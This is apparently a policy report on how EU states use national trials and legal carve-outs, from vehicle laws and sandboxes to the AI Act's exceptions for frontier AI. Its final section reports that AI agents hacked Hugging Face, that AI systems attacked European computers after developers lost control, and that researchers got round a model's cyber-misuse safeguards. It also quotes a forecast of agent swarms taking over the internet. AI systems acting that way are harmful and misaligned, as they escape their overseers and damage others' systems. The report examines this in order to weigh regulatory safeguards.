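ESMA's reviewers found weak checks behind one Maltese licence, and the ECB found them at banks in larger states. Icelandic supervisors also failed, though more because they lacked capacity than because they wanted to attract firms.

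No state is known to have loosened its checks because another had done so. Belgium, France and Germany responded to the Cypriot firms by tightening the rules on what those firms could sell or advertise, and France threatened to refuse passports.

The common rules became stricter after Icesave and again with the 2018 limits on CFDs, each time after savers or clients had lost their money or access to it. Enforcement became stricter for large banks when the ECB took over their supervision. For crypto firms, it still depends on the authority in their home country.

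## What regulators have learned from national trials

Regulators learned from Icesave and the Cypriot betting firms only after clients had lost money. Supporters of national trials hope regulators can learn such lessons earlier and on a smaller scale, with one state trying a new product or rule while the others watch. How much the others learn depends on how the state runs the trial and what it publishes.

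### What other countries need from a trial

A trial has to start from a question that its results could answer, such as whether driverless shuttles injure more people per kilometre than buses on the same routes. "Does the technology work here?" is too vague, since almost any outcome short of a disaster would count as a yes. The state also needs a comparison, because a year without accidents may only show that the roads were quiet. Other authorities need to see the data, including the failures, so that they can check the first state's conclusions. Whoever revises the common rule also needs a duty to consider the results, or a good trial may change nothing outside the state that ran it.

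The Dutch tests of Tesla's system met all of these conditions except publication of the results.

### Two national laws on driverless vehicles

Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in July 2021. It covers Level 4 on an industry scale from 0 to 5, at which a vehicle drives itself within set limits and can stop safely without human help. EU approval rules at the time assumed that every vehicle had a driver, so Germany was filling a gap in the common rules more than departing from them. The official reasoning for the ordinance that completed the law, in a Bundestag document, describes the national rules as a stopgap until the EU adopted common ones.

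An operator needs two approvals before it can register an autonomous vehicle, according to Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The federal vehicle authority, the KBA, checks the vehicle, and an authority of the federal state approves the area where it will drive. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch off the driving function or approve a manoeuvre, but does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the radio link to the supervisor fails, the vehicle must stop in a safe place by itself.

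In June 2021, France issued its own decree allowing automated vehicles on predefined routes or zones from September 2022 (Connected Automated Driving, *France takes lead on allowing automated driving on public roads*, 2021). The French government (2021) had notified the Commission of its plans in December 2020 and received a reply three months later, so the Commission could read the French plans before it finished its own rules.

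### What the EU took from them

The Commission adopted Regulation 2022/1426, the first EU rules for approving driverless systems, on 5 August 2022. The German ordinance had taken effect only five weeks earlier, and the Commission had already consulted the public on its own draft that spring, according to Hogan Lovells' *German Federal Council clears the way for autonomous driving* (2022). The Commission could draw on legal ideas from Germany and France, but not on experience with vehicles operating under their laws.

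The EU regulation probably borrowed some of its approach from German and French rules. It covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two points, and automated parking. The first two uses closely resemble the German operating areas and the French routes, and the trade publication Autovista24's *Germany wants to lead the autonomous-driving revolution* described the German law as a basis for European law. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, though, because developers were already limiting their vehicles to small areas for technical reasons, which any legislator would have noticed.

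The EU regulation has also influenced national rules, and a later draft decree by the French government cites it. German law still requires that a driverless vehicle neither impair road safety nor endanger life, whereas the test in international standards is the "absence of unreasonable risk". In its 2026 position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, urged the government to adopt the international wording. Bitkom's members would benefit from a less absolute test, but Bitkom is right that no vehicle can be risk-free.

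### A cap as a way of learning

The EU regulation limited makers to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The Commission gave its reasons in a July 2022 answer to a member of the European Parliament, quoted in the Bundestag research services' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). Makers had tested only a few prototypes worldwide, and small series would let regulators gather experience quickly with the first commercial vehicles and write rules for larger series by July 2024. The industry expected to build few vehicles in the meantime anyway, so the cap had little effect on it.

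A cap limits both the harm from a bad design and the evidence about its safety. Suppose a maker registers 1,500 driverless taxis and each drives 60,000 km in a year, for a total of 90 million km. By the formula used for the Dutch Teslas, a year without deaths would rule out only rates above about 33 deaths per billion km, more than six times the Dutch average. The fleet would produce much better evidence on minor collisions and sudden stops if operators reported them in the same way.

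The Commission missed its 2024 target. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) lifted the cap only for automated valet parking. These systems may not exceed 30 km/h, and they must avoid every collision with people or objects in their path and pass a set of test scenarios. The Commission justified this by saying that the products were ready for mass production and that UN rules on steering and braking now covered them, but it cited no results from vehicles registered under the cap. Taxis and shuttles on public roads, where regulators would learn the most from a trial, remain capped at 1,500 per type. Governments at the UN adopted a worldwide regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

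### What Germany's experience has shown so far

On 27 April 2026, the KBA told the Bundestag's researchers that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit, although the law had been in force for almost five years. Companies had used a separate trial permit, and by June 2024 the KBA had approved 91 systems for trials, about ten of them at Level 4. These trials take place in many cities, but Bitkom complains that in practice a responsible person still has to be in the vehicle. The trials therefore show little about what happens when nobody is there to take over.

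The main lessons have been administrative. Germany's transport ministry wanted a central system instead of different exceptions in each federal state, but left the approval of operating areas to the states. Bitkom reports that local authorities now interpret the requirements differently and sometimes recheck abilities that the KBA has already approved. A 2024 federal guide was meant to make their decisions more uniform, but it is only a recommendation. Other EU countries could learn from this before dividing the same task between national and local offices.

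Industry associations and several studies consider the lack of internationally harmonised rules the biggest obstacle, because a system that makers can sell only in Germany is not profitable. Common rules may be necessary for a market, but they were not enough to create one for Level 3 systems, which let drivers look away until the car prompts them to take over. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approvals for such systems that met an international UN standard. In early 2026, both companies announced that they would drop the feature from their flagship models, citing high costs and low demand.

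Germany evaluated its 2017 law on Level 3 driving too early for the results to help. The government's report, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren*, is dated 14 April 2021. A study cited by the Bundestag's researchers found that Level 3 systems had still not reached the market by 2022, so the evaluation had almost no ordinary use to examine. By April 2021, the bill on driverless vehicles had also been before parliament for five weeks.

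### What the British sandbox did for firms

A regulatory sandbox lets firms develop or test products under an authority's supervision and guidance, sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one in 2015, for financial technology firms. The FCA selects applicants whose products are new and likely to benefit consumers, and gives each a case officer. Each firm tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months and submits a final report.

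Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, measured whether entering the sandbox run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helped firms raise money. Firms entered in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so they could compare firms already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. The FCA had selected every firm in the comparison, which addresses the objection that it picks better firms. The main sample covered 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019.

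After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms still waiting to enter, or roughly $700,000 more at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 6%. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result. The gain peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. In the published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli and colleagues also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

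The 15% figure mixes how often firms raised money with how much they raised, and it depends on the unit of currency. This is because the economists used the logarithm of one plus the capital raised, and most firms raised nothing in most quarters. Methods that handle zeros better also showed a gain, but the change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the same scheme. Sandbox firms did better than similar firms outside the scheme, but they did not clearly improve after taking part, which suggests the FCA had mainly selected good firms. The samples were small (46 sandbox firms for company accounts and 38 for fundraising), so the study could have missed a gain of the size Cornelli and colleagues measured.

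Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and they raised more money. This may be partly because other firms could learn what the regulator would accept. After an equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, later platforms knew that it would probably accept the same method from them. But sandbox firms were concentrated in industries that already had many fast-growing start-ups, so some of the growth might have happened without the sandbox.

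### What the sandbox taught regulators

Neither team measured whether the FCA wrote better rules because of the sandbox or whether customers lost less money. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to assess the effects on consumers and financial stability. The final reports must have given the FCA information it would otherwise have lacked, but a regulator in another country benefits only if it can read them.

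*Designing effective regulatory sandboxes* (2025), by the data policy think tank CIPL, advises authorities to publish exit reports or summaries and to use what they learn when they revise policy. It also advises them to protect commercially sensitive information, since fewer firms would apply without that protection. A summary of what went wrong and how the authority responded would serve both aims better than a full test file.

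Another problem is that the FCA requires a well-developed test plan and safeguards for customers, so it mostly observes careful firms. Their results are weak evidence of how a product would perform at an ordinary firm. Admission also signals the regulator's approval to investors, and the funding gains were largest for small, young firms, which investors know least about. That approval gives the regulator a reputational stake in the firms it is supposed to be testing.

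### The first AI sandboxes

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox and closed it in June 2026. The sandbox received 44 applications, and 11 systems finished the programme, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. Participants trained on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, adapted their systems and then went through a compliance check. The ministry did not publish how many systems met the requirements at the start or which requirements caused the most trouble.

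The main product of Spain's sandbox is a set of 16 guides, announced in AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, wrote 13 of them on technical matters. The guides are not binding, but they are useful to developers and authorities elsewhere because the EU's official standards are not ready. Participants also worked through duties that will not bind them until December 2027, which let them look for unclear requirements before they had to comply. The sandbox tested whether developers could comply with the rules, but it did not test whether compliance makes a system safer.

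Germany's pilot was smaller and used two cases to establish what companies expect from an AI sandbox, which services it should offer and how to organise it, according to ZEVEDI (2026), a German centre for responsible digitalisation.

Other states have moved slowly. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) counted five that were setting up sandboxes, four that intended to, and 16 that had not communicated any plans. Some may be waiting to copy Spain, as the free-riding models predict, but the law was also changing. In July 2026 legislators postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to August 2027 (*Testbed Europe*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). The AI Act will require authorities to report the lessons from their sandboxes, including any recommendations for changing the Act, which would give AI trials a formal way to influence the common rule.

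### How much of this others can use

| Case | Compared with | What others can see | Route into a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish nitrite limits | states with higher limits | years of ordinary use | Commission review of the EU limits |
| Dutch tests of Tesla's system | newest Teslas without it | number of tests, no results | EU vote, then the UN rule |
| German law on driverless vehicles | nothing yet, as no vehicle has an operating permit | number of permits | EU regulation, written at the same time |
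| British fintech sandbox | later entrants and outsiders | funding of firms | the FCA's own rules |
| Spanish AI sandbox | no comparison published | 16 guides | reports under the AI Act |

Denmark's limits gave other countries the most useful evidence about safety, although Denmark had not designed them as an experiment. From the schemes that governments present as experiments, regulators have mostly learned about procedure, such as how to divide up a permit, run a sandbox or document an AI system. This saves other authorities work but gives them little basis for deciding whether to relax a safety requirement.

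In most of these cases one state ran a trial first, but its neighbours lacked results they could check. Economists usually worry about a different problem, that states will run too few trials.

### The four signs

There is no sign that firms gathered in the states with the most permissive trials. No vehicle had entered regular driverless operation under Germany's early law by April 2026, and nobody has shown that firms moved to Britain for its sandbox.

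No outsider has re-examined the products, so it is hard to judge how thorough the checks are. German companies complain of too many checks, which at least does not suggest leniency.

Sandboxes spread quickly, reaching 57 countries by 2021, often because governments wanted to build up their own fintech sectors. These governments were copying one another to compete, but a sandbox does not necessarily loosen the rules, and neither team of economists tested whether protection fell.

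The EU gained its first common rule for driverless vehicles and has relaxed the Commission's cap only for slow parking systems. This has probably raised the safety floor slightly, though the caution came from the cap, not from the results of national trials.

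## Which exceptions the EU AI Act allows for frontier AI

Spain's sandbox helped developers prepare for duties that did not yet apply to them. A government that wants frontier AI in use sooner than the rules allow needs a stronger measure, such as a clause that exempts a developer from a duty. The AI Act has several such clauses, which differ widely in who decides and in the proof of safety required. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's current text with the July 2026 changes marked.

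### What a state could speed up

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. If training it took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that it is among the most capable models and poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model against misuse, assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

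The EU AI Act's duties for frontier AI do not require approval before release, so member states have no waiting time to shorten. They also cannot waive these duties, because the Act contains no national derogation from them and only the Commission enforces them.

Waiting times apply only to some systems, which are the products that developers build on models. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness and keeping critical infrastructure safe. Coding assistants and office agents are not on the list, however capable their models. Most frontier AI products can therefore go on sale in all 27 member states without a prior check, and the exceptions matter for a smaller group of sensitive uses.

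### Article 46 step by step

Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority can grant a local, temporary permission only after a reasoned request. The permitted grounds are public security and the protection of life and health, the environment, key industrial assets and key infrastructure. Attracting investment is not a permitted ground, though a government could try to present a struggling factory as a key industrial asset.

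Under Article 46(3), the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The article therefore waives formal proof of compliance but not the requirements. Emergency pesticide permits are less strict about whether the underlying requirements are met.

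Developers of most stand-alone systems normally check the systems themselves, but under the exception a public authority has to reach its own conclusion. A developer that is confident in its system may therefore find it easier to finish its own check than to use the exception, while one that is not confident can offer the authority little evidence. However, the Act does not specify how the authority must reach its conclusion, so a hurried authority might simply accept the developer's documents.

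The exemption in Article 46 could save more time for biometric systems that need an outside assessor. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as that assessor, so the same authority could be responsible for both the check and the exemption from it.

In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may also start using a system without permission for exceptional reasons of public security or when there is a specific and imminent threat to life, as long as they request permission during or soon after the use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. Discarding the output removes stored data but cannot undo an arrest or an evacuation.

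The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states of every permission, though it may leave out sensitive details of police operations. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified. If a state objects or the Commission has doubts, the Commission consults the state that gave the permission and the companies involved, then decides whether the permission is justified. The authority must withdraw a permission that the Commission finds unjustified.

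A single government can therefore trigger a review, but the states do not vote as they do on new vehicle technologies. The Commission has no deadline for its decision, and Article 46 does not suspend the permission during the review, so a permission lasting a few months could expire before the Commission rules.

### In force, with nothing yet to waive

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for stand-alone systems and those for AI in regulated products, which now start on 2 August 2028. The delay covers the sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI that deal with the classification of systems, the requirements, and the duties of developers and users. It does not cover the chapter's fifth section, which contains Article 46, so that article still applies from 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's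 *Article 46*.

The article has no practical use until December 2027, because the Act does not class any system as high-risk before then. A government could start running a grid control system this winter without permission under the AI Act, although other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, would still apply.

A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the deadline has to follow the new rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, this exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.

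This protection may be short-lived for frontier AI, because developers replace their models often and a new model would probably count as a significant change. But the prospect of losing the protection gives customers a reason to keep an old model running, even if the newer one is safer.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding for high-risk systems and complains that the July changes were "more cosmetic than real" and merely gave the EU more time. That delay is a large concession on the safety floor, because it applies to every developer in every member state, and none has to prove anything to benefit. The legislators' reason was that the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. This is a fair argument, since a check against missing standards proves little, but it does not make the systems in use before 2027 any safer.

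### Who supervises which system

The Commission's AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for certain AI systems since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or another company in the same group, but they also include AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

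National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of AI system even when one company made both the model and the system, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes another exception as covering systems "used for law enforcement", but the Act's article refers more narrowly to systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. That exception does not seem to cover an agent that an AI company builds on its own model and sells to the police.

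The table shows how this affects Article 46 once the high-risk rules apply.

| What a state wants to admit early | Supervisor | Who decides an Article 46 request |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Commission | nobody, as the article does not cover models |
| A developer's hiring system, built on its own model | AI Office | unclear |
| A hiring system built on another company's model | national authority | national authority |
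| A developer's grid control system, built on its own model | national authority | national authority |
| AI in a medical device | national authority | nobody, as only medical device law's own derogation applies |

The Act does not make clear who would decide an Article 46 request for a developer's own hiring system. Article 46 gives the power to "any market surveillance authority", which the Act defines as a national authority. The July amendment gave the AI Office the powers of such an authority, but the relevant article refers only to powers in the enforcement section, which does not include Article 46. For sandboxes, by contrast, legislators wrote explicitly that references to national authorities can mean the AI Office.

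Other parts of the amendment suggest that the AI Office should decide. According to the preamble, the AI Office needs all the powers that market surveillance authorities have under the Act. An authority can grant an Article 46 permission only after judging whether the system meets the requirements, and that judgment looks very much like the supervision that only the AI Office may carry out. The AI Office is also responsible for any outside check that the systems it supervises need before sale, and it would be strange if another body could waive that check.

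Arguably, nobody can grant the permission, because national authorities are no longer responsible for these systems and the AI Office has not gained this power.

The wording of the articles slightly favours the national authority, because a preamble can help interpret a law but cannot create a power that the articles leave out. The objection procedure also makes sense only if a national authority decides first, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which would otherwise review its own decision. If this reading is right, a state could admit a leading developer's system against the AI Office's wishes, and the system could stay in use until the Commission ordered the state to withdraw the permission.

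### How exclusive supervision limits cautious states

The AI Office's role also restricts states that want to be stricter. A national authority that suspects a developer's own system of breaking the Act can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Germany was in a similar position when it doubted Italy's approval of Fiat diesels, but its complaint was about another government's decision, whereas under the Act the problem may be that the central supervisor is slow or short of staff. Legislators seem to have anticipated this, because the amended Act requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

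Member states may adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does, and stricter laws on remote biometric identification. On other subjects, they would generally need the Commission's approval under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to exceed the Act's protections.

### National security and defence

The widest exception is in Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems from the Act if they are put on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. A state that uses this exception does not have to notify the Commission, prove that the system is safe or set an end date.

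The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the military exclusion. If an army and a civilian hospital service use the same agent, the civilian use falls under the Act. The exclusion also refers to systems, not models, so a developer that supplies the same general-purpose model to armies and the public seems to keep its duties for that model.

The Act adds that it does not affect the states' own powers over national security, which encourages governments to apply that label broadly. The EU's Court of Justice has resisted this in other fields. Its 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, on phone and internet records, held that a national security purpose alone does not put a measure outside EU law. But the court can rule only if someone brings a case, and other states may never learn that the AI system exists.

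### Police use of face recognition

The Act bans nine practices and lets states allow exceptions to one of them, the police use of live face recognition and similar systems in public places. The ban applies in each state unless that state passes a law to relax it, and the state must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days.

The law can allow live identification for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects of listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

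Police must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities each time they use real-time biometric identification in public. Those authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes a summary. This procedure is considerably stricter than Article 46's urgent route, which sets no deadline in hours and involves no judge. But the procedure mainly tests whether a use is necessary and proportionate, not how often the system identifies the wrong person. The exception matters little for frontier AI now, but an agent that could search live camera feeds for a face would probably fall under it.

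### A developer's own claim that its system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a developer decide that its system is not high-risk although the system belongs to a listed area such as employment or education. The system must not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
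- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- prepare material for an assessment

A system that profiles people, which means processing their personal data automatically to evaluate them, is always high-risk.

The developer must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment shortened the registration form. An authority can ask to see the reasoning but does not have to approve it. The claim is valid in every member state and has no expiry date, so it applies more widely and lasts longer than any permission a government can grant under Article 46.

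The conditions suit simple tools better than frontier agents. A program that sorts incoming documents into categories performs a narrow procedural task, but an agent that reads applications, writes to candidates and arranges interviews does not. A developer could try to claim the exception by dividing the agent's work into small steps and calling each one preparatory, and whether the claim succeeded would depend on how closely an authority examined it.

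The July amendment made a similar distinction for safety components, the category that covers AI in power grids and other infrastructure. AI used solely to improve performance or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A grid agent would therefore remain high-risk if its failure could cause a dangerous blackout, even if its developer described it as a tool for optimising performance.

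### Sandboxes

Participants in a sandbox under Articles 57 and 58 must still meet the Act's requirements. The main legal benefit is that authorities may not fine them for breaking the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable for harm they cause to others, and the authority can stop a project if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced.

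When a sandbox ends, the authority writes an exit report on the results. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies elsewhere must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent. The Commission also has to ensure that taking part in one state's sandbox has the same legal effects across the EU. A sandbox therefore resembles passporting, because a favourable report from a lenient authority would help a developer in 26 other states. The effect is weaker than that of a financial licence, since the system still has to pass its normal checks.

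The reports are less useful to outsiders because the Commission can read one only if the developer agrees, and the public only if both the developer and the authority agree. But the authorities do publish their annual reports, or summaries of them.

It is doubtful whether a frontier developer can bring its own system into a national sandbox. The July amendment allows the AI Office to set up an EU sandbox for the systems it supervises, and confirms the states' right to run sandboxes for the systems "under their supervision". This suggests that a developer's own agent belongs in the EU sandbox, which the AI Office does not have to create and where smaller firms would have priority.

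### Tests under real conditions

Article 60 lets a developer test a high-risk system on real people before sale. The developer submits a plan to the market surveillance authority of the state where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it for up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.

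Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. In police tests, consent is unnecessary if seeking it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved. Qualified staff must oversee the system, and it must be possible to reverse or ignore its decisions. The developer must report serious incidents and send the final results to the national authority, but Article 60 does not require anyone to pass those results on to other states. The doubt about Article 46 also applies to Article 60, which refers to the national authority even for systems that the AI Office supervises.

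The European Union's July amendment extended Article 60 of the AI Act to products such as medical devices and lifts. It also created Article 60a for a second list of products, including cars, aircraft and now machinery, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. A state may allow tests of AI in these products after it has adopted a framework and notified the Commission. The developer and the authority must agree on a plan, and the authority's silence does not count as agreement.

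Article 60a adopts most of the conditions of Article 60 but omits the requirement that decisions be reversible. This is understandable, because nobody can reverse a car's decision to overtake. Consent is also harder to apply on a public road. The Act requires it from people who take part in a test, and it is unclear whether that includes a cyclist whom a test vehicle passes.

Sector laws, such as those on vehicles, still apply to tests under Article 60a, but only to the extent that they don't prevent the testing the article permits. This could give states considerable freedom if they interpret the rule broadly.

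### A frontier agent in hospitals, six months early

Suppose a health ministry wants to use an AI agent in its public hospitals, but the company that built the agent and its underlying model needs six more months to finish the checks.

The AI Act would not prevent the ministry from starting in June 2027, six months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. The agent could stay in use without the checks until August 2030 if its design did not change significantly. However, an agent that diagnoses patients would still need approval under medical device law, which already applies.

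Whether the ministry can start in 2029 depends on what the agent does. An agent that books appointments and drafts letters is not high-risk, so the hospitals can use it immediately. The Act would require the developer to tell patients they are dealing with an AI if that is not obvious, but this would not delay the start.

The Act lists agents that triage emergency patients as high-risk. If such an agent is not also a medical device, the ministry can request permission under Article 46 to protect life and health. A new epidemic would probably count as an exceptional reason, but a years-long shortage of nurses should not, though governments have renewed emergency pesticide permits for pests that return every summer. An authority would then have to conclude that the agent meets the Act's requirements. It is unclear which authority, because the company built the agent on its own model.

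A hospital could legally become the provider of an AI system without intending to. This would happen if it used a company's general assistant to rank emergency patients when the company had not offered the assistant for high-risk uses. That would settle who supervises the system. A national authority would do so, because the model and the system would no longer come from the same company. The hospital would also take on all the provider's duties. If the company had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to hand over its documentation, and without that the hospital could hardly prove that the system meets the requirements.

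An agent that recommends treatments is normally a medical device, so Article 46 does not apply. Instead, Article 59 of the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices allows a national authority to admit a specific device without completed checks if its use is in the interest of public health or patients. Unlike Article 46, it does not require the authority to conclude that the device meets the normal requirements, so the agent with the most direct influence on treatment could be admitted under a looser rule. In exceptional cases, the Commission can extend the permission to the whole EU.

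The ministry could also run the first six months as a test under Article 60, which fits the time limit. Staff would need to be able to overrule the agent, and patients would have to consent. Getting consent is feasible in a clinic with scheduled appointments, but much less so in an emergency department, where some patients arrive unconscious. If the agent were a medical device, the developer would also have to follow the EU's rules on clinical studies. A test would delay wider use, but it would at least produce results and require the developer to report serious incidents.

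### The exceptions side by side

The table sorts the Act's main exceptions by the five questions that distinguish carve-outs, with Article 39 of the vehicle regulation for comparison.

| Exception | Looser or stricter | Where it is valid | Who decides | How long it lasts | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, Article 39 | looser | one state, plus those that accept it | national authority, then the Commission after a vote | until the EU decides, then at least 36 months | at least as safe as the rule, with test results |
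| Early use, Article 46 | looser on checks only | one state | national authority, subject to the Commission | limited period, no maximum | authority concludes that the system meets the requirements |
| National security, Article 2(3) | looser | no limit in the Act | the state | no limit | none |
| Police face recognition, Article 5 | looser than the ban | one state | national law, then a judge or independent authority | limited for each use | necessity and an assessment of effects on rights |
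| "Not high-risk" claim, Article 6(3) | looser | all states | the developer | no limit | the developer's own assessment |
| Sandboxes, Articles 57 and 58 | looser on fines | one state, but reports count in all | national authority or AI Office | limited, can be extended | safeguards in an agreed plan |
| Real-world tests, Articles 60 and 60a | looser | the state of the test | national authority | six months, plus six | a plan, consent and oversight |
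| Systems already on the market, Article 111 | looser | all states | nobody, it is automatic | until a significant redesign, or 2030 for public authorities | none |
| Workers' protection, Article 2(11) | stricter | one state | the state | no limit | none |

Article 39 is the only clause in the table that requires developers to pass an equivalence test. The AI Act also has an equivalence test, but it works at EU level. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where developers of AI in certain products can skip parts of the Act because the laws on those products protect people equally well. A member state cannot use this test to admit a new system on its own.

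If the EU authorises a new vehicle technology as an exception, the Commission must start to adapt the common rule. The AI Act, however, does not require the Commission to review the rule after a state admits an AI system under Article 46 and nobody objects within 15 days, nor does it require the state to report how the system performed.

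## Whether the safeguards on carve-outs would hold for frontier AI

No government can yet use Article 46 of the AI Act on a frontier system. The best evidence on whether its safeguards would hold comes from Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 and the sudden withdrawal of two American models in June 2026, both of which accidentally tested similar safeguards.

### The case for letting one state go first

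The case depends on four premises, and most people who defended one of them in 2025 and 2026 were not arguing for national exceptions.

One premise behind carve-outs is that delays to AI releases do harm. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU compared with the United States. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that John Lidiard of GovAI thinks policymakers should weigh the harm late access does to citizens and businesses. According to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, though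 60% had not.

These figures give only weak support to an exception from the AI Act. GovAI attributes most of the delays to data protection law, which Article 46 does not waive. Europeans waited for the top-ranked model only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Even then, developers could build on the model from the first day.

Supporters also argue that real use reveals faults that tests miss. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, outside testers and the American and British governments had by then spent thousands of hours trying to get round its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Three days after the release, the US government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round them. Testing before release had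 therefore missed something, but expert testers rather than ordinary customers found the gap, and a trial in one country's hospitals or ministries would probably not have exposed it.

Vehicle approval gives some support to the premise that small states can act sooner, since Lithuania and Estonia accepted the Dutch decision on Tesla within weeks. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes EU rules that took years to negotiate and are hard to change but not hard to remove. A national trial would be one way around the difficulty of changing them. But the study also found the rules too weak for their own goals, which is not an argument for exceptions. A small state that decides quickly may also do so with few staff, as Iceland did with its banks.

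The last premise is that a government can stop a trial that goes badly. This is largely true for an AI system that runs on its developer's servers, as Anthropic's customers learned in June.

### The case against

Opponents first point to harm that crosses borders. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned in November that incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell state that capable AI systems attacked European computer systems this year after their developers lost control of them.

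Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, predicting that within six to twelve months a swarm of cooperating agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). If that is even roughly right, the country where a customer first installed the agents hardly matters.

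The claim that states gain a lot from hosting AI firms has less support. The leading Western developers are American, and where they put offices and data centres depends little on which state first allows an AI agent in hospitals. Governments do press for their own industries, though. Talks on the July amendment to the AI Act nearly collapsed over the treatment of industrial AI, a dispute that involved Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, according to the newsletter AI Central. Germany was a large state seeking lighter rules for its existing manufacturers, as it did after the diesel scandal, rather than a small state trying to attract foreign firms.

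Some critics doubt that looser rules would bring much investment. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (January 2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argued that delaying the AI Act would not give Europe the scale or capital it lacks and would damage its credibility as a rule-maker. A national exception would do even less to add scale or capital.

The remaining objection, that a release is hard to undo, depends heavily on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

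### Can a permission stay in one country?

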